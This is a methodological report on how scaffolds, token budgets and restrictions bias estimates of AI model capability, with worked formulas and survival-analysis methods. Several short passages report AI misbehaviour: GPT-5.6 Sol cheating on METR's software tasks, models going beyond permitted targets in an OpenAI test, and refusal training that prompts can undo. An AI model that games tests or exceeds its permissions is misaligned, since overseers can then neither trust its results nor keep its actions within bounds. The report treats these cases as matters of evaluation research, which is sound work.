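# Inferring an AI model's capability from performance under scaffolding, compute and deployment limits

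## What latent capability is and what stands between it and a score

Developers, governments and researchers evaluate AI models to find out what the models can do. They give a model tasks under a particular setup of software, spending and rules, and record how many it completes. The result depends on the setup as well as the model, though readers usually attribute it to the model alone. The same model can do far better or worse when the setup changes.

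This report is mostly about large language models. A large language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of learned parameters. It takes in a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a score to every token that might come next. Other software does everything else. It turns text into tokens, picks the next token from the scores and feeds that token back in. For longer work, it also stores notes, runs tools and carries out the actions that the model's text calls for. This software is called the scaffold, or harness.

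In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark (a set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule). The tasks are unfamiliar games whose rules and goals an AI system must work out without instructions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, for about $26,000, and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, for about $19,000. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work.

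The two runs also used different reasoning settings, but that probably explains little of the gap. The lower score came from the maximum setting and the higher one from a setting below it. With reasoning set to none, Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter, according to the technology site TNW (*OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*).

Whether Astra's capability is 62.7% or 99.9% depends on what "capability" means, since neither figure is a mistake.

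A scaffold is only one of the conditions that matter. A compute budget is the most a model may spend on a task while running, usually counted in tokens. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* has a separate category for competition entries that ran under strict limits of this sort. A deployment restriction limits who may use a model or what it may do, as when a safety filter blocks some answers or a developer withholds a tool. One can write all of this as a function:

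Y = f(A, S, B, R, T, ε)

Here Y is observed performance, meaning the recorded score. A is the model's own ability, S is the scaffold (including the wording of the prompt), B is the budget, R is the restriction and T is the task. ε is chance, which comes in because the software usually draws each token at random from the likelier ones. Elicitation, the effort to get a model to perform as well as it can, has no separate term because it consists of choosing S and B well and sometimes getting R lifted. The effects need not simply add together. A larger budget may help one model a great deal and another not at all, and A may be many abilities instead of one number.

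The line between A and S is also not entirely firm. Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* identifies the model with the bare token-scoring function and counts everything else as background conditions, but calls this choice largely conventional. As a rule of thumb, it suggests that a feature that stays the same across all evaluations of a model may as well count as part of the model. If every evaluator of Astra left the adapter's memory switched on, that memory would in effect move from S to A.

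### What a score might be an estimate of

An estimator is a rule that turns data into an estimate of an unknown quantity. One estimator divides the number of tasks solved by the number set, so a model that solves 40 out of 50 gets an estimate of 80%. The bias of an estimator is the difference between its average result over many repetitions and the true value. For example, a model might finish 70% of a class of tasks when allowed two million tokens per task, and 50% when allowed one million. An evaluator who stops every attempt at one million tokens will get scores scattered around 50%. More runs will narrow the scatter, but the scores will still underestimate the model's success rate at two million tokens by 20 points on average.

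The same scores are unbiased, though, as an estimate of what the model does with *one* million tokens. The constraint is the same in both cases, but the quantity being estimated is different.

One possible target is performance under stated conditions, meaning the average of Y over tasks and chance with scaffold, budget and restriction fixed at specified values. Astra's 62.7% estimates this for the Standard harness at maximum reasoning. The constraint cannot bias the estimate because it is part of the quantity's definition. The score can still mislead if it is reported without its conditions. Astra's 99.9% was widely quoted beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, and TNW admits that its own launch coverage repeated the pair without a caveat. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, where Astra's lead is about 55 points rather than about 92.

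People worried about misuse generally want something else, the best performance attainable within a stated class of conditions. Call the class C. The target is then the highest average score that any combination of scaffold, budget and restriction in C would produce, because an attacker will look for the best set-up within reach. A constraint that the evaluator imposed and that members of C escape can now cause bias, and the bias runs downward. If C includes the Provider Adapter, 62.7% understates Astra's best by at least 37 points. (There is a smaller error in the other direction. An evaluator who tries fifty prompts and reports the top score has partly selected for luck.)

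The trait itself, A, is a quantity assumed to stay fixed while the conditions change. Model rankings rely on this assumption, whether or not their makers state it. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, point out that a leaderboard position amounts to a claim about a latent capability, and they measured how much other factors contribute to it. Across more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, who had contributed a model explained about 9% of the variation relevant to rank, more than the model's architecture or deployment category did. Part of that 9% reflects unrecorded differences in training rather than error, but a reader of the ranking would normally credit it to ability.

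A constraint biases an estimate of the trait whenever it changes the score and the analyst attributes the change to A. The estimate can be too high or too low. For example, a model tested under loose conditions looks more capable than it is when compared with one tested under tight conditions. Using the same harness for every model does not fully remove this bias. Harding and Sharadin argue that identical conditions may hold back some models more than others, so a fair comparison should give each model the conditions that suit it best.

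There may be no stable trait to estimate. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a consistent pattern of performance over groups of similar test items, and makes no claim about a hidden quantity that produces the pattern. Anyone who does believe in the trait cannot observe it and has to use a proxy, an observable quantity that stands in for it. For example, someone deciding whether to let a model file their taxes wants to know its ability to do mathematics, and a score on a set of mathematics problems is a proxy for that ability. Kearns (2025) gives this example in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* and also shows how a proxy can track the wrong thing. Standard statistical methods for extracting a "capability" from many benchmark scores often return something close to a measure of the model's size.

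### Reliable success, if the model tries

Philosophers have argued for over a century about what it means to say that someone *can* do something, and Harding and Sharadin apply part of that debate to language models. They start from what they take to be the working view in machine learning, that a model can do something if there are some conditions in which it does it reliably. This view uses the best-attainable target and adds a threshold for passing.

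Their objection is that success can be a coincidence. A model told to output 57 whatever the question will answer 23 + 34 correctly without doing any addition. They therefore require that, under some background conditions, the model reliably succeeds across many queries whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at the task. They call this directedness "trying", without implying will or intention. An evaluator can test for it without examining the model's internals. The answer should change if 23 becomes 24, but not if the question is reworded and the sum stays the same. The evaluator discards outputs that fail the test and measures how often the model succeeds in the rest.

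*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) uses a related distinction from linguistics and psychology between what a system knows (competence) and what it does when prompted (performance). An English speaker who can't follow a sentence with several nested clauses still knows the grammar but has run short of working memory. Infants drop their toys as if they expected nothing to fall, yet they stare longer at an unsupported object that floats than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they know about gravity but lack motor control. Removing or allowing for such limits does not always reveal a hidden competence. Researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim, in case the vocal tract had been the obstacle to speech, but Nim never acquired the syntax.

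Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, restate the distinction without the word "knowledge", defining competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. One of their examples is an experimental model that can refine its internal state for a variable number of rounds before it answers. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because the ____ "were too big". The model favoured "jars" after a few rounds and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more, though only the amount of computation had changed.

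The trouble is in the phrase "ideal conditions", because it is not obvious how ideal they may get.

### A million attempts, or a purpose-built tool

Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a million attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%, and in three million attempts it is about 95%. Should we then say that the model can solve the problem?

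*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines capability by the probability of success under a compute budget. To exclude "lucky guesses", it sets one threshold below which success counts as practically impossible and a higher one above which it counts as reliable. A one-in-a-million success rate would presumably fall between the two.

Harding and Sharadin consider a more extreme case, an imaginary model called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It would eventually produce any given answer, but they hold that it has almost no abilities. Their demand for reliability rules it out, at least if one counts single attempts. However, they also treat the procedure for sampling a model's outputs as a background condition, and a scaffold might reliably succeed by drawing three million answers and passing on only one that an automatic proof checker accepts. Their test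 for trying does not obviously rule this out either, since the final answer changes with the problem and holds up when the problem is reworded. The same would be true even of UNIFORM, given an absurd number of draws. To exclude UNIFORM, one has to apply the test to the raw drafts, which don't depend on the question. That requires deciding where the model ends and the scaffold begins, which Harding and Sharadin themselves regard as a matter of convention.

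The idea of competence is somewhat more useful here because it draws attention to where the knowledge is. If an outside checker picks the right answer from the model's attempts, much of the knowledge is in the checker, but if the model can pick it out unaided, the model has more knowledge than its success rate suggests. In practice, it may be enough to report both numbers: one in a million for a single attempt, and 95% for three million attempts with a checker. The first is relevant to a patient who asks a medical question once, and the second to an intruder who loses nothing by failing.

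Tools raise a similar difficulty. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over puzzles that ask a model to continue an analogy between strings of letters. Language models do well on these puzzles, but worse when the alphabet is scrambled. Some researchers concluded that the models lack a general capacity for analogy. Others replied that the scrambled version requires counting letter positions, which is not analogy and which language models do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. If the reply is right, an interpreter removes an obstacle, but the model must still work out the analogy itself. A tool with a stored table of solved analogies would supply the tested skill. Many tools fall between these two, and it is often hard to tell whether a given scaffold reveals ability or adds it.

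OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports much better results for GPT-5.6 Sol when the model's reasoning was retained between steps and long contexts were condensed. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the new score as 38.3%, against 7.8% in the official harness. That is nearly a fivefold rise, whereas OpenAI's title claims a tripling, so the company may have used a different baseline. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, responded that harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" are off limits, while general-purpose settings open to all of a provider's users are acceptable if the developer reports them along with the cost. This rule leaves Sol's ability unknown, but it defines a class C of permitted setups, so the best score attainable within C has a definite value, even if finding it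 takes a long search.

### Capability and propensity

How often a model tries to do something, usually called its propensity, is separate from how often it succeeds when it tries. Harding and Sharadin argue that when developers train a model on human feedback to refuse harmful requests, the training mostly reduces how often the model tries and leaves its underlying ability alone, since a little further training or a cleverly written prompt brings the behaviour back. An outside filter that caught every harmful answer would likewise hide the model's ability without removing it.

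Their account has a problem if the training worked so well that no prompt could ever get the model to try. It might still be true that the model *would* succeed if it tried, yet most people would say that it had lost the ability. They acknowledge this and suggest also requiring that some action that would lead to success be practically available to the model, meaning that the model is reasonably likely to take it.

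A propensity score can look like a capability score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task will go beyond the targets it has permission to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in production, did so 48% of the time, and Astra did so 0% of the time. OpenAI built the test and reported the results itself. The results measure what the models tend to do, so Astra may still be able to go out of bounds.

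Confusing the two leads to a failure of identification. A quantity is identified if, even with unlimited data, only one value of it could have produced that data. Suppose an evaluator records only whether a model completed a forbidden task, and it did so in 9% of runs. The model might have tried in 10% of runs and succeeded in 90% of those attempts, or tried in 90% of runs and succeeded in 10% of them. More runs of the same kind would not distinguish these cases. Counting attempts as well as successes would, provided the evaluator can tell a real attempt from a half-hearted one. Inferring a model's ability from its choices raises the same problem, and the usual remedy there is to assume invertibility, meaning that each choice, given everything else observed, corresponds to exactly one level of ability.

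## How an omitted constraint biases an estimate of capability

An omitted constraint is a condition that affects a model's score but is missing from the analysis. If someone concludes that one model is more capable than another because it scored higher, an omitted constraint can bias that conclusion only if it differs between models or over time and those differences are correlated with capability.

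### Where the argument can fail

Sometimes the constraint has little effect. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues raised the token limit on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, from a typical 16,000 to 10 million (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). Scores rose by only 0.3 points on average, while two other benchmarks gained about 12 points from larger limits. Omitting the token limit from a HealthBench comparison is therefore probably harmless, at least with their scaffold and the six models they tested.

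A constraint that has no effect on current models' scores can also lower the scores of later models. PaperBench asks AI agents to replicate machine-learning papers. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr notes that the human experts in the original comparison scored about twice as high as the best agent but had four times as long. He says the difference in time may have been reasonable in April 2025, because the best models then stopped improving after a few hours. The same time limit would lower the score of a model that keeps improving for longer.

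If the constraint is the same for every model, it lowers all the scores. The differences between them are unchanged as long as each score drops by the same number of points, which is a stronger assumption than it seems.

If the omitted constraint varies but is unrelated to capability, it adds noise. For example, some evaluators might allow a million tokens out of habit and others five million. Any particular comparison may be wrong, but over many models the errors mostly cancel and the average trend is about right. With only two models the errors can't cancel, because any difference in budget favours one of them. The noise does more damage if someone uses the scores to predict something else, such as how useful each model is at work, because random error in a predictor flattens the estimated relationship.

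An analyst who knows the constraint can compare models under the same one or adjust for it, but papers often leave it out, so nobody outside the original team can do either. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited thousands of academic papers that evaluate language models. Only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, disclosed whether the reasoning was switched on. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of specialised and general-purpose machine-learning models, checked the twelve comparisons it relied on most and found that only four controlled or reported the compute budget.

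### The formula

Let Y be the score, as before. Let X be the variable whose effect the analyst wants to know and Z the omitted constraint. X could be the year of a model's release, or it could equal 1 for one model and 0 for another. Suppose that

Y = a + bX + cZ + ε

Here b is the true effect of X with the constraint held fixed, c is the effect of one unit of the constraint, and ε is chance, unrelated to X and Z. For a token budget it is convenient to count Z in tenfold increases, so that going from one million tokens to ten million adds 1. Suppose also that the constraint tends to change with X:

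Z = d + fX + v

where v is whatever part of Z has no linear association with X. Substituting this into the equation for Y gives

Y = (a + cd) + (b + cf)X + (cv + ε)

An analyst who fits a line to Y and X alone will therefore estimate b + cf instead of b, the true effect of X. The bias, cf, is the constraint's effect on Y times its association with X. It is zero if either c or f is zero, positive if they have the same sign, and negative if they have opposite signs. Collecting more data of the same kind only gives a more precise estimate of b + cf.

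### A ranking that reverses

Suppose Model A scores 60 with a budget of one million tokens. Model B would score 55 with that budget, but it gains 10 points for every tenfold increase. Its evaluator allows it ten million tokens, so it scores 65 and ranks above Model A. If X is 1 for Model B and 0 for Model A, then b = −5, c = 10 and f = 1. The estimated difference is −5 + 10 × 1 = 5 points in Model B's favour.

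Whether the new order is a mistake depends on how Model A would perform with more tokens. If it also gains 10 points per tenfold increase, it would score 70 at ten million tokens and stay ahead at every shared budget, so the new order is wrong. If Model A gains nothing, Model B is the better choice for anyone who can use ten million tokens. In that case, Model A leads below about 3.2 million tokens and Model B leads above that, so the correct order depends on the budget.

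Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, found crossings like this when they gave four openly available models between 64 and 4,096 tokens per question. On grade-school mathematics problems with 256 tokens, LLaMA-3.3 70B led GPT-OSS 20B by 62.4% to 48.6%. With 1,024 tokens, GPT-OSS was first at 92.3%, 12 points ahead of the next model. Some changes of leader happened because models ran out of tokens before finishing. On harder mathematics problems at the largest budget, GPT-OSS came first overall with 71.0%, but Qwen-3 32B came first, with 86.7%, on the problems that all four models had finished. These budgets are small by current standards, so the experiment is better evidence that reversals happen than of how often they happen among the strongest models.

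Scaffolds can cause the same error. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) warns that when two teams each test a model in their own best scaffold, scaffold quality confounds the comparison, and that forecasts based on those scores have the same error.

### A trend that is too steep

Now let X be time in years. Suppose models improve by 5 points a year at a fixed budget, a tenfold larger budget adds 10 points, and evaluators increase their budgets tenfold every two years. Then b = 5, c = 10 and f = 0.5, and the measured trend is 5 + 10 × 0.5 = 10 points a year. Half of the apparent progress comes from larger budgets. Extending the trend for four years gives a predicted gain of 40 points, which will be right only if budgets grow another hundredfold. At a constant budget, the gain would be 20 points.

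In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated the yearly trend in scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with and without a control for the cost of running the benchmark. They used scores from April 2024 to November 2025 and converted each score p to its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), to allow for the ceiling at 100%. Among the models that offered the best performance for their price, the trend was 1.30 logits a year without the control and 0.68 with it. Over a year, a score of 50% would rise to about 79% at the first rate and about 66% at the second.

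The formula also shows how fast prices must have risen in this sample. The price control had a coefficient of 0.57, so f = (1.30 − 0.68)/0.57 ≈ 1.09. If the price logarithms are natural, prices roughly tripled each year.

The same control had a smaller effect elsewhere, lowering the trend from 1.10 to 0.89 on SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, and from 2.6 to 2.2 on a set of competition mathematics problems. When Gundlach and colleagues looked only at the seven record-setting models on GPQA-Diamond, the trend was 1.00 with or without the control. Seven models are too few to separate the effect of price from the effect of time with any confidence, but the contrast is a reason not to treat "half of progress" as a general rule.

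It is also unclear whether price belongs in the formula as a constraint. A larger model usually costs more per token and may be more capable partly because of its size, so holding price fixed could remove some of the ability that the analyst wants to measure. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* raises a related objection about the number of tokens. Spending has risen partly because models now finish longer jobs, which also take people more work. The post proposes measuring a model's cost as a fraction of the human cost for the same task, and attributing progress to extra spending only when that fraction rises.

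According to the post, most progress in 2025 was probably not of this kind, though its graphs use invented data. One simple check, suggested in a reader's comment, is whether the cost of running models doubles faster than the length of the tasks they complete. In the formula, Z should be the budget an evaluator allows rather than the amount a model uses. The amount used may result from the model's ability, so controlling for it can make the estimated trend too flat.

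### The same limit for everyone

The examples so far have assumed that every model gains the same amount from a larger budget. Suppose instead that an old model and a new one both score 50 at one million tokens, but the old one gains 5 points for each tenfold increase in tokens and the new one gains 15. At 100 million tokens they score 60 and 80. An evaluator who stops both at one million will report no progress, even though the evaluator applied the same limit to both models and disclosed it.

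In symbols, let z be the number of tenfold increases above one million tokens. The gap between the models is

(a_new − a_old) + (c_new − c_old)z

where each a is a model's score at one million tokens and each c is its return to budget. The constraint has no association with the model here (f = 0), so the earlier formula gives no bias. But that formula assumed a single c. When the returns differ, the gap depends on where the evaluator sets the limit. The same is true of trends. If each year's models gain 2 points more per tenfold increase than the previous year's, the trend at one million tokens will be 4 points a year lower than at 100 million.

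Some evidence suggests that returns have changed in this direction. The UK's AI Security Institute reports larger continued gains for newer models than for older ones on cybersecurity tasks, and its *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit changes how fast the frontier appears to move.

Models can also differ in how many tokens they need to reach the same score. On a benchmark of reasoning over long documents, MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that one group of models needed ten times as many tokens to match the scores of another group with about ten times the training compute. Extra tokens make up for less training only up to a point.

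METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that evaluators usually report a score at one fixed level of spending. That is enough for most purposes if scores reliably level off at a fairly low cost, but less useful if they are still rising at a high cost.

Unequal returns can also come from the scoring scale. Adding 1 to the logit raises one model's score from 50% to 73%, but another's from 90% to only 96%. Two models that gain equally from a larger budget on the logit scale may therefore gain very different numbers of percentage points.

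In an extreme case, a shared condition can erase the measured differences between models. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test in which seven models used the same scaffold, which made the important decisions. The models submitted byte-identical answers, so their scores contained no information about which model was better.

The table below gives the direction of each error, assuming that the constraint is tighter than in the conditions the reader cares about and that loosening it raises scores. "Abler" means abler under those looser conditions.

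| Omitted constraint | Level | Ranking | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, with equal returns to loosening it | Too low | Correct | Correct |
| Constant, but abler and newer models gain more from loosening it | Too low, especially for abler models | Gaps too narrow; order may reverse | Too flat |
| Independent of ability and date, with equal returns | Too low | Any pair may be wrong, in either direction | Correct on average, but noisier |
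| Correlated: looser for abler and newer models | Too low, especially for weaker models | Gaps too wide | Too steep |
| Correlated: tighter for abler and newer models | Too low, especially for abler models | Gaps too narrow; order may reverse | Too flat |

The case in the last row can arise innocently. For example, an evaluator with a fixed budget can buy fewer tokens from a more expensive model.

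Loosening a constraint does not always help. Guedes de Souza and Panisson found that on 3% to 19% of questions, depending on the model and benchmark, a model lost a correct answer when given more tokens, even after excluding attempts that ran out of tokens. More tokens had the opposite effect on most questions. Where loosening a constraint lowers performance on average, the errors in the table change direction.

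### Is a score at least a safe minimum?

Every entry in the "Level" column is too low, which seems to support the common defence of imperfect evaluations that a model is at least as capable as its score shows. This defence works if the successes are real, but several things can raise a score above the ability it is supposed to measure.

Contamination can bias an estimate, because a model that has seen the test questions during training may have memorised the answers. Selective reporting, which Kearns also lists, can bias it too, and has distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a popular public leaderboard.

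It is not clear how much this matters overall. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared two sets of capability estimates, one from benchmarks on which leading developers publish results and one from other benchmarks. The differences were not much larger than those from splitting the benchmarks at random. That is some evidence against severe gaming, although the comparison would miss any inflation that affected both groups equally.

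If people report only their best result, luck alone can push the score above the model's usual performance, so the score is no longer a reliable lower bound on capability. A model that solves each of 100 tasks half the time will average 50 per run, but the best of 20 complete runs will be about 59.

A generous scoring rule can have a similar effect. McFadyen and colleagues allowed a model up to 999 submissions and gave credit if any of them was correct. When they counted only the first or last submission in runs without feedback, the success rate fell on most benchmarks. The more generous score therefore overstates how often the model would succeed for someone who reads only one answer.

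Some answers earn credit even though the task wasn't done. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, a scorer that checked the form of the answers gave a fabricated set of records the same score as the correct set.

Cheating caused a larger problem when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours.

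Counting the same attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours, according to the trade publication R&D World. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Any cheating that METR missed would still have counted as success, so even the 11.3-hour figure is not a safe minimum, although it gives no credit for the cheating METR found.

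Even a true minimum applies only to users whose conditions are at least as good as those tested. Model B's 65 is not a minimum for a user limited to one million tokens, who will get 55. Two minimums also don't show which model is more capable. If Model A can score at least 60 and Model B at least 65, Model A may still be better.

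## Compute budgets that cut attempts short

When a model reaches its token limit without solving a task, evaluators normally record a failure, but they have only observed that the model had not solved the task yet. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Similarly, when a medical trial ends with some patients still alive, the researchers know that those patients survived until then, but not how much longer they will live.

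*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents, which work through a task in many steps. Let N be the amount of work an agent needs to solve a task, with N = ∞ if it would never succeed, and let L be the limit. The evaluator sees the smaller of N and L, and whether the agent had succeeded by then. The paper counts work in interactions, but tokens work equally well. A failure at the limit means only that N > L, so the agent may have needed just a few more tokens, or it might have failed however many it was given.

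*Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) gives a small example of how a token limit can make results understate a model's capability. With a limit of 115,000 output tokens, the model Flash-Next passed only 1 of 48 runs in which it had to construct a simulation, because it used up the tokens before it had written anything. On two of the tasks, it passed 1 of 8 runs at that limit and 4 of 4 at twice the limit. The instructions still stated the old limit, so the improvement came from the extra tokens and not from a change in wording.

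### Being stopped and giving up

An agent can also end a run itself. According to *AgentTime* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol tends to stop when it considers a task finished. If it stops with a wrong answer, a higher limit would not have helped, so the failure is not censored, at least as a measurement of the model in that scaffold. The model may still have the ability, since a different prompt might have made it check its work and continue.

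Evaluators therefore need to record why each run ended. McFadyen and colleagues did this in their study of token limits. When models got no feedback on their answers, 94% of runs on FrontierMath (hard mathematics problems) and 92% on SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) ended because the model kept submitting the same answer, and only 6% and 8% ran out of tokens. On TerminalBench, where models carry out tasks at a command line, 34.5% of runs ran out of tokens. These figures include runs in which the model had already found the right answer but had not been told it was right.

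Even here the distinction isn't completely clear. The software ended a run when a second model judged that at least three submissions in a row meant the same thing. If the rule had allowed more repeats, some of those runs might have produced a new answer.

### Ten tasks and two models

Suppose an older model and a newer one each attempt the same ten tasks. The older model solves four of them with under 2 million tokens each, and a fifth with 20 million. The newer model solves five with under 2 million each, and four more with 10, 20, 30 and 40 million.

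| Token limit | Older model | Newer model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 50 million | 5 | 9 | 4 |

The evaluator treats both models identically in each row, yet the measured progress quadruples. This is the case described in the previous section, where a more capable model gains more from a looser constraint.

Compute budgets mostly cut short attempts at long tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve a task with the time a skilled human would take, across 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks. The token count rose roughly as human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens.

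AISI also gives a rule of thumb that a task needs thousands of tokens if it takes a person a minute, millions if it takes an hour and billions if it takes a week. This is only a very loose guide, because it implies that an hour-long task needs about 1,000 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, while the fitted relationship allows at most 60 times as many. AISI called the underlying work forthcoming when it published these results around the start of July 2026, and no paper setting out the fit seems to have appeared since.

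The fit is itself censored, because it includes only tasks that some agent solved and so omits long tasks that needed more tokens than anyone allowed. This probably makes the relationship look flatter than it is. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates how long a task models can do without writing out their reasoning, found a steeper relationship, in which tasks that take humans ten times as long use about 15 times as many reasoning tokens.

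Human time is a much poorer guide to token use on individual tasks. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared experts' difficulty ratings with the number of tokens agents used on 500 software tasks and found a rank correlation of only 0.32. About 7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. The two studies may disagree partly because AISI counted the tokens in the successful attempt that used the fewest, while this study counted total token use. Task lengths also probably varied less in this study, which would weaken any correlation.

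### Using the attempts that did not finish

Suppose the evaluator wants to know the newer model's success rate at 50 million tokens but doesn't have enough compute to run every task that far. After 2.5 million tokens, five tasks remain unsolved. The evaluator stops two of them, chosen at random, and lets the other three continue. One succeeds at 10 million tokens, one at 30 million, and one never does.

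Counting the two stopped attempts as failures gives a success rate of 70%, and dropping them gives 7 out of 8, or 87.5%. The Kaplan–Meier method, which two statisticians published in 1958, instead keeps each attempt in the calculation for as long as it was running. The estimated share of tasks still unsolved after t tokens is

U(t) = product of (1 − dⱼ/nⱼ) over every point j up to t at which a success occurred

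where nⱼ is the number of attempts still running just before that point and dⱼ is the number that succeeded there. After the quick successes, U is 5/10. At 10 million tokens, one of the three running attempts succeeds, so U falls to 5/10 × 2/3 = 1/3. At 30 million, one of the remaining two succeeds and U falls to 1/6. The estimated success rate is about 83%.

The true figure is 90%. The estimate differs from it because three attempts is a very small sample, not because the method is biased. Averaged over all ten ways of choosing which three attempts continue, the Kaplan–Meier estimate is exactly 90%. The average is 74% if stopped attempts are counted as failures and 92.5% if they are dropped.

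This works only if the decision to stop an attempt is unrelated to how many tokens it would have needed, given whatever else the analyst has accounted for. Stopping attempts at random guarantees this, but stopping the ones that look hopeless violates the assumption. In the example, if one of the two stopped attempts is the one on the impossible task, the other three all succeed and the estimate is 100%. Treating an agent that gave up as censored is a similar mistake, because the method then assumes that agent would have succeeded as often as the agents that kept going.

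The choice of event also affects what a survival curve measures. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) draws Kaplan–Meier curves in which the event is the agent's decision to end an episode, and an agent that reaches the 20-step limit counts as censored. These curves measure how long agents continue before choosing to stop, not how often they succeed.

If every attempt has the same limit, the Kaplan–Meier estimate is the share solved so far, and it ends at the limit. Lotan and colleagues state that each run must have some minimum chance of reaching the point the analyst cares about. They suggest that an organisation continue a random selection of its stopped runs in a sandbox, then give more weight to observed failures that were less likely to be observed. Without runs beyond the limit, the analyst has to extrapolate.

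Among attempts still running, the success rate usually falls as the token count rises. This can happen even if the model's chance of solving each task doesn't change as the attempt gets longer, because solved tasks drop out and impossible ones make up a growing share of those that remain. Suppose that five of ten tasks are impossible, and that the model has a 50% chance of solving each of the others with every million tokens. On average, it will solve 25% of the remaining tasks in the first million tokens, 17% in the second and 10% in the third.

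Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, makes this argument about time-horizon curves, which plot an agent's success rate against the time a human needs for the task. Several analysts had concluded from these curves that an agent's risk of failing per minute declines as a task goes on, but a constant risk within each task fits the shallower curves equally well if some tasks are riskier than others. Repeated runs of the same tasks help to separate the two explanations, because differences in risk between tasks make the same ones fail repeatedly. Zhao found no clear evidence of declining risk for any model in METR's repeated runs, though this result depends on assumptions that cannot be verified from the data.

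### A curve for each model

McFadyen and colleagues plotted success rates over a wide range of budgets. Their main experiment tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, three from Anthropic's Opus series and three from OpenAI's GPT-5 series. The benchmarks were TerminalBench, SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierMath, HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. They added existing data from two cybersecurity benchmarks. One has 71 capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden string. The other, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The limits for the cybersecurity benchmarks were 50 million and 100 million tokens.

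Each model made five attempts at each task under each feedback condition, using the same simple scaffold. When a conversation grew past 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary so that work could continue. In the no-feedback condition, the model received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. In the "oracle" condition, it received feedback on whether the answer was right, and the run ended once an answer was fully correct.

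For attempt i, let sᵢ be the best score it ever reaches and κᵢ the number of tokens at which it first reaches that score. The attempt's curve is

yᵢ(t) = 0 for t < κᵢ, and yᵢ(t) = sᵢ for t ≥ κᵢ

The model's curve is the average of these. For tasks scored as either right or wrong, it gives the share of attempts that had succeeded by t tokens, so one set of runs at a high limit also shows what the score would have been at every lower limit. The curve can never fall, because an attempt that reaches the right answer still counts as a success if the model later abandons that answer.

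METR points out that a curve from long runs matches the results of separate short runs only if the agent works the same way whatever budget it expects. A person with a week to spare plans differently from one with a day. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* found no significant effect from showing agents how many tokens they had left (12 passes in 16 runs against 14 in 24), but so few runs could easily miss a real effect.

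McFadyen and colleagues then compared their limits with those in published evaluations. Of the 61 sources they checked, 42 gave no token limit, and they had to convert some limits on time or turns into tokens. The table shows the average gain across models when the budget rose from the typical published level (the upper end, where budgets vary) to the study's limit. The last column gives that gain per tenfold increase in budget.

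| Benchmark | Typical budget | Study's limit | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
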